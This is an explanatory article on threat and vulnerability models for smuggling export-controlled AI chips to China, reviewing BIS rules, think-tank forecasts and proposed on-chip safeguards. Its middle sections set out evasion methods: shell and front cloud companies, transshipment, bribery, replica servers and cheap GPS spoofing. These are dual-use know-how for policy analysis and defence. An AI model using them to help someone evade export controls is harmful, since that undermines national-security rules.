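# Threat and vulnerability models for diverted AI chips

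## What a threat model for export-controlled AI chips describes

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Companies buy these chips by the thousand to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful ones to China, and for most of that time the default has been to refuse applications. Chinese buyers still want the chips, and some get them through diversion, which means moving a controlled chip to a place, owner or use that its export terms do not allow.

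A threat model is a written description of what needs protecting, who would attack it, what they want, what they can do and by which route. A vulnerability model describes the weaknesses in a chip, a process or an inspection that an adversary could use. Court files and trade records are useful mostly for the threat model, and hardware research and audits mostly for the vulnerability model. Working on either alone is a mistake, because a subtle flaw in a chip matters little while a smuggler can get everything he wants with a forged invoice.

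### Chips, servers and racks

A data-centre chip comes mounted on a card or module that one person can carry. A server typically holds eight of these, along with ordinary processors, memory, network links and power supplies, and weighs over a hundred kilograms. Servers slide into a rack, a cabinet about two metres tall. In some newer products, the whole rack works as one machine. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, sells a rack of 72 chips that work together and share liquid cooling.

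A smuggler can send loose modules by parcel, but the buyer has to find boards, cooling and technicians to run them. A server arrives ready to use, but its crate is harder to disguise. A liquid-cooled rack needs a building fitted out for it, which limits where it could go.

The choice of unit also affects inspections. Counting servers is quick, but a correctly labeled case may have nothing useful inside. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that inspectors read the serial numbers of a random sample of devices and check that the equipment runs. It cites a 2026 indictment alleging a scheme that used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. Single modules are small enough to check by mail. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS),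 a Washington think tank, proposed that owners mail randomly chosen chips to a nearby US government office, with too little notice to retrieve them from China. Shipping would cost about $50 a chip. This method suits modules that technicians already swap out better than it suits a rack built as one machine.

### The sales chain

Nvidia designs its chips and pays a contract manufacturer to make them. Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways the chips then reach customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy from a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Others buy through the wholesale trade, in which a few large distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, sell to many small resellers around the world and seldom meet the final customer. The end user, the organisation that finally operates the chip, may not be the buyer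 on the invoice.

Each seller knows its own customer but has to trust the buyers further down the chain. Nvidia knows the distributor, the distributor knows the reseller, and the reseller may be the only one who knows where the machines will run. A seller therefore loses track of the machines at the first resale. Selling directly shortens the chain but doesn't solve this problem, because a direct customer can also resell.

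The government knows little more about where chips are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs and enforces US export controls, holds licence applications and export filings. From these it can total what exporters have shipped over time, but it can't tell which chips are in a particular building today. CNAS complained in 2023 that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be. As of 2026, BIS requires inventory logs from one class of approved foreign data centre, but its general record-keeping rules still don't require them.

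An auditor could try to trace a sample of chips through invoices, waybills and warehouse records, but Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low. They argue that following every resale across borders is not feasible, so the practical use of document checks is to confirm that US companies and their subsidiaries are not selling to prohibited customers. This would limit auditors to the records most likely to be in order.

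### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The first rule on AI chips was the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages from 7 October that year. It added one entry to the US control list for chips (3A090) and another for computers and assemblies that contain them (4A090), so a chip is still controlled when it is inside a server. The rule required a licence to export these items to China, and BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial. BIS said it imposed the controls because China used such hardware in weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

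The 2022 entry covered chips that met two conditions. A chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. The entry did not cover a chip with full computing power but a slower connection.

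BIS closed that gap a year later with a second rule under the same main title, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The new rule dropped the connection-speed test, so a score of 4,800, now called "total processing performance", was enough by itself. To stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips, BIS also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip that scores only 1,600 comes under the strictest tier if its density is 5.92 or more. At that density, a chip scoring 1,600 has an area of about 270 square millimetres, so three of them reach 4,800 with roughly as much silicon as one large AI chip. For a tier of weaker data-centre chips, exporters could still ship to China if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within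 25 days.

For diversion the change in geography mattered more. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to a longer list of countries, those that it groups under national-security, missile-technology or arms-embargo concerns, minus a number of close partners. For most of the added countries it presumed approval. That presumption turned into one of denial if the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, China included. In the countries left off the list, an ordinary buyer with no such parent needed no licence for these chips at all. (BIS has changed the rules several times since 2025, and now reviews some older chips for China case by case.)

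*Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, an overview by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes two kinds of enforcement. BIS brings civil and administrative cases, while the Justice Department prosecutes wilful or knowing violations, for which individuals can go to prison. Cases start from whistleblower reports, cargo held at a port, or end-use checks, in which officials verify a buyer or look for the goods after delivery. According to CNAS, BIS carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, nine in ten of them after shipment. That total covers everything BIS regulates, which includes far more than chips.

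### When a seller answers for a later resale

A seller can follow every rule on its own shipment, and its servers can still end up in China. Whether the seller is liable depends largely on what it knew. Under the export rules, as the Bureau of Industry and Security quoted them in a 2004 notice, "knowledge" includes, besides certainty, "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. According to NYU Compliance and Enforcement, a law-school blog, this standard has been in the rules since 1996 and is aimed at wilful blindness.

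*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the "Know Your Customer" guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes how a seller should behave under the standard. It focuses on red flags, which are circumstances that suggest a shipment may be headed for the wrong place or user. Examples include a customer with little business background, a buyer who declines routine installation, and a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. If a red flag appears, the seller has a duty to inquire. If the inquiry does not resolve the concern, the seller should drop the deal or report the facts to BIS. Without a red flag, the seller may rely on what the customer says and repeat it in its own filings, unless a specific rule requires more. The seller may not deliberately avoid learning relevant facts, for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use. What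 one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge.

This does protect distant sellers, though less than it may seem to. One of the red flags that BIS added after the 2023 rule concerns orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, and its examples include advanced computing items. If a distributor orders AI servers without an identified customer, the seller must therefore find out who they are for. But a name and plausible papers may be enough to settle that, and a competent smuggler supplies both. The reseller who then sends the goods on is also liable, even if foreign (Avellar and Grunewald quote the phrase "the law follows the goods"). To arrest him, the United States needs an indictment and usually an extradition.

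### Five parts, and a reseller with 100 servers

The threat models in this field use different terms, but five parts are enough to compare them: the asset, the adversary, the route, the capability, and the consequence of failure. An invented case illustrates each part. A reseller operates in a country for which the 2023 rule requires no licence. It orders 100 servers with eight chips each through a distributor and names a local data-centre company as the end user, but the real customer is in China.

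The asset is the computing power of the 800 chips, which the controls protect by keeping it away from particular users. The chips are worth $32 million at the $40,000 apiece that CNAS assumed in 2023, but an alarm against theft would not help, because the reseller has paid for them and nobody has stolen anything.

The two adversaries are the reseller and the customer. The reseller wants to make a profit and stay in business, so he fears discovery. The customer wants machines that will run for years and has much less to fear from a US court. Later work sorts adversaries into three classes by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery.

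The route begins with a lawful sale and a genuine delivery. The goods then pass through a third country on the way to their real destination, a practice called transshipment. Only the onward leg to China needs a licence, and by then the distributor is no longer involved.

As for capability, the reseller needs credit, a registered company, a cooperative freight forwarder and convincing documents. He does not need to open a server. His customer may have engineers, a laboratory and as much time as the work takes, but does not use them in this scenario.

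The consequences of failure depend on how many chips are diverted. CNAS estimated in 2023 that a laboratory needed thousands or tens of thousands of chips to develop a frontier model, and the largest training runs have grown since. One shipment of 800 would not equip such a laboratory, but about a dozen would bring it close to 10,000 chips. In the same paper, CNAS said that smuggling into China should ideally be limited to tens or hundreds of chips a year in total, which this one reseller could exceed with one shipment. Eight hundred chips would also be useful for the military and surveillance tasks that BIS named in 2022, which don't require a frontier model.

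The vulnerability model for the same case lists the points at which the plan could have failed. The distributor accepted the end user's name. Either no official visited, or one visited and read only the labels. The servers did not report their location. Some of these weaknesses are easy to reduce. A hundred servers of this kind draw roughly a megawatt, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) treats doubt about a site's power, cooling and space as a sign of possible diversion, as Morrison Foerster point out. The distributor could have made the reseller's job harder by asking for proof of the power supply. The servers' failure to report their location is harder to fix, and any fix has to take the customer's engineers into account.

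### What a chip can prove, and who is holding it

The main tool for querying a chip is attestation, a cryptographic proof of which chip is responding and what software it runs. Usually, the manufacturer places a secret key in the chip and vouches for the matching public key. To check the chip, a verifier sends it a new random number. The chip uses its secret key to sign that number together with a digital fingerprint of its software, and the verifier tests the signature against the public key. Replaying an old response fails because the random number is new each time. A valid response identifies the chip and its software but not its location or owner, although a verifier who also times the response can learn something about the chip's distance.

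In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked industry about going further, with chips that use such keys to restrict themselves. Its example was a group of up to 256 AI chips that work together freely but exchange no more than 1 gigabyte a second with the outside in at least one direction. BIS suggested that it could exempt such products from the chip controls. The keys would sit in "tamperproof" silicon, and the whole proposal depends on that silicon resisting tampering.

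A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine. For example, a hospital that rents a cloud server can process its records inside the protected part, and the server's administrator should be unable to read them. Before sending any data, the hospital can use attestation to confirm that the protected part is genuine and runs the expected software.

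Both tools are much harder to rely on when the adversary has physical access, meaning it can handle, open and alter the hardware for as long as it likes. Such an adversary can measure the machine, rewire it and replace its parts, while an attacker on the network can only send data and see what comes back.

The holder of a diverted chip is the adversary, whereas the owner of the hardware in an ordinary data centre is usually a defender. That owner pays for fences, cameras and guards, vets the staff, and loses customers if someone breaks in, so chip designers can leave much of the physical protection to him. When a chip is diverted, the fences and guards protect the adversary instead. A cloud customer who distrusts the provider has a similar but smaller problem, because a commercial provider has a reputation to lose and little reason to take its own machines apart.

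The secret at stake is also different, because the hospital wants to protect its records, while the holder of a diverted chip owns all the data on it and wants the chip's key. With the key, another machine in the country where the chip is supposed to be could answer as if it were that chip. A holder of 800 chips can also ruin ten of them while learning how to get at the rest. His main constraint is that he wants the rest to work afterwards, so an attack that destroys each chip it opens helps him only if what he learns from one carries over to the next.

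## 2022–2023: the first accounts of how chips would be smuggled

The first people to model chip smuggling expected smugglers to rely on companies, paperwork and freight, and paid little attention to attacks on the hardware. They had very little evidence. By mid-2023 Reuters had found vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China who could supply small numbers of Nvidia's A100 chip, and a video on a Chinese site showed someone with four of the newer H100s. Some of those A100s could have entered China before the controls of October 2022, but nobody had been able to buy an H100 there legally at any time.

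The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) on 4 October 2023. The study tried to estimate how many chips "China-linked actors" could smuggle in 2025 if they aimed for large quantities and the United States took no new measures against them. The term covers people with ties to the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, whether the state employs them or merely tolerates them. Grunewald and Aird acknowledge that assuming a large-scale effort and no new US measures raises the estimate, so their figures for 2025 are not predictions. For 2023, they guessed that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China, with a 95% range of 25 to 5,000.

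They defined large-scale smuggling as more than 25,000 chips a year, which they thought could sustain at least one Chinese AI laboratory. By one estimate, OpenAI had used roughly that many A100s to train GPT-4.

### Shell companies and cloud companies

Grunewald and Aird thought buying the chips would be harder than moving them, because Nvidia was the only source of the best ones. They dismissed theft as risky and hard to repeat, and expected used chips to be too few or too old. They thought it 80% likely that a smuggler could exceed 25,000 chips a year only by placing many small orders with distributors or bulk orders with Nvidia and the server builders. They outlined a smuggling scheme for each of these two methods.

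In the first scheme, smugglers set up shell companies in several countries. Each one poses as a start-up, trading firm or similar business and buys about 100 chips a year from a distributor. Another shell company relabels the chips as uncontrolled products and ships them to China, most likely by air. The estimate starts with 21 distributors in suitable countries and assumes that their number grows 1.7-fold by 2025. It also assumes that 60% of distributors would sell to a shell company at any given time, that three shell companies succeed at each of these, and that 2% of the chips are lost or seized. Multiplying these central values gives about 6,300 chips. The published central estimate is only 1,500, so the simulation behind it must involve more than these values.

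In the second scheme, smugglers open about two small cloud companies as fronts, rent space in existing data centres and order servers in bulk. Each company buys 8,000 chips a year, keeps a fifth of them for actual customers and sends the rest to China. An inspector would find a working data centre with paying customers. An export enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that such a scheme sounded feasible and could go unnoticed for years.

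| Estimate for 2025 | Central value (chips) | 95% range | Chance of more than 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies, small orders | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 | 13% |
| Cloud companies, bulk orders | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 | 33% |
| Overall judgement | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 | about 20% |

The overall judgement is lower than the figure for cloud companies, partly because of a suspicion that large-scale smuggling is harder in practice than it looks. The top of the range is more than a thousand times the bottom, so the estimate rules out very little. It does show that large-scale smuggling was plausible, and that a few bulk buyers could matter more than dozens of small ones.

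The bulk scheme would also add only about 3% to the cost of each chip, compared with 25% for shell companies, if the smugglers charged just enough to break even. Even the expense of running a fake cloud business, spread over thousands of chips, is small relative to their price. Actual prices in China were far above break-even. An A100 sold for about $19,000 there in 2023, nearly double the normal price, although a general shortage explained part of the difference.

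### Which countries, and how much smuggling

The study named ten countries from which smuggled chips were likely to be shipped onward: India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. For buying chips, the most important factor was how much demand a country would normally have, since a big order from a tiny company in Laos would make Nvidia suspicious. The next most important were, in order, weak rule of law, a government neutral or friendly towards China, and a Chinese-speaking population. For shipping chips onward, busy ports and cargo airports mattered most. Experts consulted for the study said that many smuggled goods pass through Singapore despite its strict law enforcement, because inspectors can check so little of the traffic.

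BIS had nine export control officers abroad. The one in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, so a single officer was responsible for six of the ten countries. Closing a shell company could take years, while opening another took days. Requiring licences for a few more countries would not help much either. By the paper's estimate, adding Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would cut the shell-company scheme by perhaps a tenth, since each country handled only a small part of it.

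Grunewald and Aird expected smuggling to increase because of two trends. The controls set a fixed performance limit while the best chips kept improving, so the performance gap between legal and smuggled chips would widen. Chinese buyers might also pay more as AI systems became more useful. Shortages of legal chips and cheaper smuggling methods would also encourage smuggling, while more enforcement or the risk of diplomatic embarrassment would discourage it. They left the internal politics of the Chinese party state for others to study.

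According to the study, legal supply was the main thing holding down smuggling in 2023. Nvidia was selling the A800 and H800 in China, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections. The study tentatively suggested that almost nobody would have bothered to smuggle the originals if there had been enough of these. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around BIS's connection-speed test. BIS dropped that test thirteen days after the study appeared, so nobody found out how far a good legal supply would have limited smuggling.

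The CNAS paper followed on 24 October, with Tim Fist as lead author and Grunewald as co-author. It drew on the earlier study's analysis and simulations, so its forecast of thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, if smugglers aimed for that many, is not independent confirmation. It was more specific about who the smugglers were. CNAS thought independent entrepreneurs were doing most of the smuggling in 2023, and that organised, state-backed networks would come later as AI became a higher priority for the Chinese state, industry and military. As a precedent, it cited Iran's and North Korea's smuggling of goods for their nuclear programmes.

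### A registry and random checks

Both papers put a chip registry first among their proposals. In Grunewald and Aird's version, anyone who exported or resold a controlled chip would report its serial number, end user and destination building, so BIS would know which chips should be in each place. Grunewald and Aird were also confident that BIS needed more money, and suggested roughly $50 million. They were less sure about four other proposals: stricter checks on customers, licences for sales to key third countries, a programme across US agencies to secure the supply chain, and inspection programmes run by Southeast Asian governments. If the United States adopted all six, they expected the chance of more than 25,000 chips being smuggled in 2025 to fall from one in five to one in twenty or less.

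One CNAS proposal would require a licence for large orders. BIS would normally grant it, but the seller would have to visit the end user's site, have staff in the United States approve the sale, or bind the customer by contract to get permission before reselling. These conditions would hinder a shell company with no site to visit, but a front company would pass a visit made before the servers were moved elsewhere.

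Random inspection deals with this weakness. Suppose a share f of a buyer's chips is missing. A chip picked at random from the buyer's list is present with probability 1 − f, and n chips picked this way are all present with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 5% and n = 60, the second term is 0.95^60, or about 0.046, so the chance of finding a gap is about 95%. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. If the reseller with 800 chips in the earlier example had lost 40 of them, 60 checks would find a gap about 96% of the time.

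CNAS applied the same reasoning to the whole world. It assumed a stock of 1 million exported chips and asked how many checks would give a 90% chance of noticing if 10,000 were missing. Here f is 1%, so 229 checks are enough. Repeating them every six months takes about 460 checks a year, which CNAS rounded to one chip in every 2,000. The number of checks needed rises as the stock grows, because 10,000 missing chips become a smaller share of it. With 10 million chips abroad, the programme would need about 5,000 checks a year.

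CNAS guessed that about 5% of AI chips fail each year. At that rate, technicians already remove 100 of every 2,000 chips, and inspection would add only one more. CNAS estimated that a full programme would cost about $11 million a year, nearly all of it for staff and other fixed expenses.

A clean result means that if 10,000 chips had been missing, the checks would have found at least one of them nine times out of ten. The probability that nobody smuggled 10,000 chips is not necessarily 90%, because it also depends on how likely such smuggling was to begin with. If the checks do find one chip missing, somebody may simply have thrown away a broken part and forgotten to report it.

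Random checks are much more likely to catch the cloud company than the shell company. A cloud company that has sent 80% of its chips to China will fail at least one of three random checks more than 99% of the time, provided the inspector chooses the serial numbers instead of checking whatever is in the racks. If BIS checks one chip in 2,000 each year across the whole stock, it has only about a 5% chance of picking any chips from a shell company that bought 100, and the owners may have dissolved the company by then. A network of 100 such companies would produce about five missing chips a year, enough to reveal a problem but not to catch most of the companies. CNAS suggested directing more checks at risky buyers, which would help if BIS could identify them. It also suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer while that part of the market stayed small, which a patient smuggler could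 exploit by making many small purchases.

These percentages hold only if the list is accurate. If a reseller doesn't report a sale, the inspector looks in the wrong place, and a chip that was never registered can't be selected for inspection. The inspector and anyone else who knows which serial numbers will be checked must be honest, and the inspector must be able to tell a real chip from a replica. CNAS planned for staff to examine each chip with a high-resolution camera and read its identity with a plug-in scanner, in under ten minutes. It did not estimate how often a good copy, such as the replica servers alleged in the 2026 indictment, would pass.

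If an inspector recognises only one replica in five, a buyer who has replaced 5% of his chips is as hard to catch as one who is missing 1%. Sixty checks then have about a 45% chance of catching him, instead of 95%. If the inspector can't recognise replicas at all, no number of checks will help.

### Several tactics on one route

In April 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, published Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*. The paper divided smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, getting past customs, leaving the port and passing through third countries. Harithas described 11 tactics across these stages and argued that earlier writers had underestimated the effect of combining them.

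Most of the tactics are old, including bribery, false descriptions of cargo and hiding goods inside someone else's shipment. Harithas compared chips with drugs and conflict diamonds. He rated how likely each tactic was to escape detection, and gave a low rating only to carrying chips on the body. The ratings are his own judgements, supported by cases that mostly involve other goods. In one case, Hong Kong customs officers found integrated circuits under wood pulp in 15 containers in 2023. Such cases involve smugglers who were caught, so they are evidence that a tactic is used but not of how often it works.

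Which of the 11 tactics would work also depends on what the smuggler is carrying. Harithas calculated that 609 H100s would fit in a small freight box. Grunewald and Aird expected smugglers to move mostly whole servers, which are too big to hide under clothing. One tactic, taking chips apart, usually ruins them, so it would suit someone who wants to copy the design but would be useless to a laboratory that needs computing power.

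Harithas mainly argues that each added tactic makes the whole operation much harder to detect. Simply multiplying the probabilities gives the opposite result, because a longer route adds chances to fail. A shipment that must pass four independent checks, each with a 20% chance of catching it, gets through only 41% of the time. Harithas concedes that one badly forged document can ruin an operation and that his claim does not rest on simple probabilities.

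The claim makes sense when one tactic weakens the check on another. Suppose customs officers scan 10% of containers, and a scan reveals hidden chips 90% of the time. They then catch 9% of such shipments. But officers choose containers partly by how suspicious they look. If the smuggler ships through an established trading company with consistent paperwork, the chance of a scan may fall to 2%, and officers would catch only about 1.8% of the shipments. The scanner's 90% success rate, which hasn't changed, therefore greatly overstates how well the defence works.

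Bribery can do more damage, because one corrupt official may be responsible for several checks. Two independent checks that each catch half of all shipments would let a quarter through, but if the same bribed official does both, everything gets through. Smugglers can also choose their port, so an average detection rate across ten ports is a poor guide to the chance of catching a shipment sent through the weakest one. In each of these cases, the rate for a single tactic depends on conditions that a competent smuggler would change.

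Longer routes also help smugglers because investigators must trace a missing shipment through more companies and countries. Harithas therefore wanted to concentrate defences at the start of the route. The United States would certify distributors, require digital shipping documents and restrict buyers to approved freight companies, which would report any consignment that did not arrive within two to four weeks. These measures would make it harder to divert goods on the way to the first buyer, but would do little to stop a cloud company from taking delivery and sending the servers to China a month later.

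Harithas, a former official of Singapore's foreign service (Export Compliance Daily, 2024), also doubted that more money for BIS would be enough. Customs agencies in third countries see the goods, but they have traditionally focused on imports, where they collect duties. Many lack good scanners or trained staff, and they have little reason to slow down their own ports for a US policy. He proposed small regional teams and better software for them because he thought most weak controls come from a lack of resources.

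### What nobody had tested

The most influential figures in the 2023 forecasts were guesses. Grunewald and Aird assumed that 60% of distributors would sell to a shell company, but nobody had placed test orders to see how carefully distributors check small customers. Their 2% loss rate assumed that customs officers would usually fail to recognise a controlled chip. They acknowledged that these figures were guesses and gave wide ranges to reflect the uncertainty.

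They also assumed that large companies take compliance seriously. They mentioned that an Nvidia employee might ignore warning signs for a bribe or a promotion, but they put no number on this in their listed assumptions for the two schemes. This could matter a great deal, because a smuggler with help from inside the seller might not need a convincing front company.

The mail-in checks that CNAS proposed would work only if the notice was too short for a smuggler to bring a chip back from China undetected. That depended on the deadline and on the smuggler's freight connections. Nobody had tried sending random return requests.

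It was also unclear whether smuggling on a large scale needed the Chinese state. Both 2023 papers tied their large numbers to a deliberate effort by people linked to China, while CNAS thought that the actual smugglers were mostly entrepreneurs. If high prices alone could draw in enough entrepreneurs, large volumes might arrive without anyone in Beijing planning them. (By 2025, CNAS, in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), put the number for the previous year at somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips.)

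The two 2023 papers barely covered how buyers would react to defences built into the chip. Grunewald and Aird mentioned in a footnote that future chips might switch themselves off if anyone but their rightful owner had them, and left the details to other researchers. A distributor's paperwork would not stop a buyer from trying to disable this defence in a laboratory, and how hard he would try depends on what kind of adversary he is.

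## 2024: three classes of adversary and the protection each calls for

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, January 2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers sorted these adversaries into three classes. They studied mechanisms inside the chip that enforce export rules or let owners prove what they are doing with it. They called anyone who tries to get around such a mechanism an adversary, whether a hostile state or an ordinary company avoiding a regulation.

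A 2024 classification divided the settings in which a chip might operate into three classes. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are "very averse to being discovered". In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid getting caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and don't care who finds out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) quotes these definitions in full and adopts them.

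| Class | Spending on attacks | Attitude to discovery | Possible example | Protection that may be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Little | Very averse | An international cloud company under close government supervision | Firmware, using security features that chips already have |
| Covertly adversarial | Substantial | Wants to avoid it | A front company that diverts servers and hopes to keep buying | Tamper-evident hardware and occasional inspections |
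| Openly adversarial | Very large | Indifferent | A state-backed laboratory in China that holds smuggled chips | Tamper-resistant hardware that works without inspections |

The examples are illustrative. The last column roughly matches each class to one stage of CNAS's proposed rollout.

The classes leave out the adversary with little money and nothing to fear, such as a small company in Shenzhen with 16 smuggled chips. It can't afford to develop an attack, but it could buy or download one that somebody richer has developed. That would help if the attack is software, which the company could use almost for free, but not if it requires a laboratory and weeks of work on each chip.

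### The security module and the operating licence

CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip has valid, up-to-date software and firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware). It could also check for an operating licence, a renewable digital key without which the chip stops working or runs at reduced capability. If a check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

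Much of the technology already exists. iPhones block the installation of unauthorised applications, and Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Mithril Security, a start-up, demonstrated how an Intel processor's security module could be used to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model (Wired, 2024). But as CNAS acknowledged, manufacturers don't usually design commercial versions of this technology to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

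The module would force updates because a chip's firmware may turn out to have a flaw after export, and the holder of a diverted chip would rather keep the flaw than install the corrected version. He might also install the correction and then go back to the old version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats roll-back protection, which makes a chip refuse earlier firmware once it has a newer version, as critical for rules that change over time. The paper also warns that it is unclear how well current chips would resist a determined adversary.

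Roll-back protection doesn't help if the holder never installs the update. A chip kept offline can't detect that a newer version exists. An operating licence could solve this problem, because it expires and the issuer can refuse to renew it until the chip runs the new firmware.

O'Gara and colleagues describe how such a licence could work. The issuer, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator, signs each licence with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can alter, so it can detect forgeries. Each licence names one chip, so the owner can't use it on another. It also has a serial number, and the chip rejects numbers it has already passed, which prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. A meter on the chip counts down the amount of work the licence allows. Intel already sells licences on a similar principle, which unlock functions of a chip the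 customer owns.

Clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations, are simple to meter. A chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second uses about 3.9 quadrillion in 30 days. If each of the reseller's 800 chips arrives in China with that allowance and nobody renews it, the customer gets a month of computing and then has $32 million of idle hardware. Storing the chips in a warehouse doesn't use up the allowance, because the meter counts only cycles. A smaller allowance would give him less computing, but honest customers would have to renew more often, and an outage at the issuer would stop their machines sooner.

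Licensing stops diverted chips only if the issuer knows about the diversion. Otherwise, the reseller can request a licence for each chip from his office in the transit country and email the files to China. Each file has a valid signature and names the right chip, so the chips keep running. Licensing is therefore a good defence against a thief whose victim reports the loss, but a poor one against a reseller whom nobody suspects. CNAS recognised that its mechanisms would need a way to track who owns each chip, and some form of inspection where tampering was a concern.

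### From firmware to tamper-resistant hardware

CNAS proposed introducing the protection in stages. First, firmware updates would add an early version of the operating licence to chips the United States already planned to export to places with a high risk of diversion. CNAS presented this as an extra precaution, not as a reason to allow exports that were otherwise too risky. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), firmware is the fastest way to deploy a hardware-backed off-switch, but a sophisticated physical attack could defeat it.

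The next stage is tamper-evident hardware, which shows if someone has opened it. CNAS thought this could be secure enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the chips. Later generations would be tamper-resistant, meaning that they withstand tampering, and would need fewer inspections.

Inspections make up for weaker hardware because tamper evidence lasts. Suppose a company opens ten chips to extract their keys. If this leaves a permanent mark, every later inspection is another chance to find it. If each annual inspection has a 20% chance of picking a marked chip, the chance of discovery over four years is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The company could throw the marked chips away, but it would then have to explain why ten registered chips are missing.

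Whether that deters the company depends on what it has to lose. In the simplest model, an adversary cheats if

G > p × L

where G is the gain, p is the chance of discovery and L is the loss if discovered. A reseller who would gain $8 million, and would lose $40 million in assets and future business, stops being interested once p exceeds 20%. He doesn't need to find the hardware difficult to open. For an openly adversarial holder, L is close to zero, so even certain discovery does not deter him. Only hardware that actually keeps him out will work.

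CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of serious technical effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the same CNAS report for an estimate of another four years before enough chips in use have the mechanisms. The total is five and a half to eight years, so if the firms had started in January 2024, enough chips would have the mechanisms between mid-2029 and early 2032. CNAS warned that the need for highly effective controls could become acute within several years.

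The lower estimate now looks optimistic. In April 2026, Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that need research and lack working prototypes. One difficulty is that the established methods of detecting tampering wrap the chip in special packaging. AI chips need heavy cooling and very fast connections to neighbouring chips, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out, and both have to pass through that packaging.

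CNAS wanted to reward firms with market access for building an agreed set of security features. The Commerce Department could promise not to extend the controls to new countries, or could relax its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. The department would choose the features by studying the likely attackers in each export setting. Public prizes for finding flaws would test the hardware before anyone relied on it in harder settings, such as exports of controlled chips to China.

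This gives the classes a practical use, because a chip's security features would determine where a firm could sell it. But if Commerce put a country's buyers in too mild a class and relaxed a rule as a result, it would allow weakly protected chips to reach the people most likely to break that protection.

### Sorting location claims by fear of discovery

Later in 2024, Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* applied similar reasoning to claims about where a chip is. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published the paper, as it had the 2023 smuggling forecast. Their test was whether an adversary would still cheat if he might be caught.

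The simplest methods let the chip work out its own position, for example by GPS, or infer it from nearby radio signals or the chip's internet address. GPS can be accurate to about three metres, but IAPS reported that equipment costing around $200 can fake it. Brass and Aarne thought such methods were probably adequate only against an adversary who is very worried about being caught, such as an international company that a government supervises strictly or that depends heavily on its good standing with regulators. Anyone with 800 chips to hide could easily afford the $200 equipment, so nearly all the protection comes from the company's fear of discovery.

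For adversaries with a moderate or strong reason to cheat despite the risk, they recommended measuring signal delay, which is harder to fake, though technically advanced adversaries could still manipulate it. They expected that combining it with a central chip registry would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state adversaries.

A chip can also stop reporting its location. IAPS counted silence as suspicious behaviour that regulators could investigate. A supervised company would want to avoid an investigation, but a laboratory in China can ignore regulators. Brass and Aarne's answer was region locking, in which a chip that can't prove its location stops working or loses some capability, such as fast connections to other chips. Silence would then limit the use of the chip even for a holder who doesn't fear discovery, unless he can disable the lock.

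### When the chip changes hands

A state-backed reseller doesn't fit neatly into any one class. He may have access to a government's money and laboratories, which suggests the openly adversarial class. But he behaves covertly because he can go to prison and will lose his business if his supplier finds out. His backers may also prefer secrecy, since even a state that is indifferent to US courts may want him to deliver another shipment next year.

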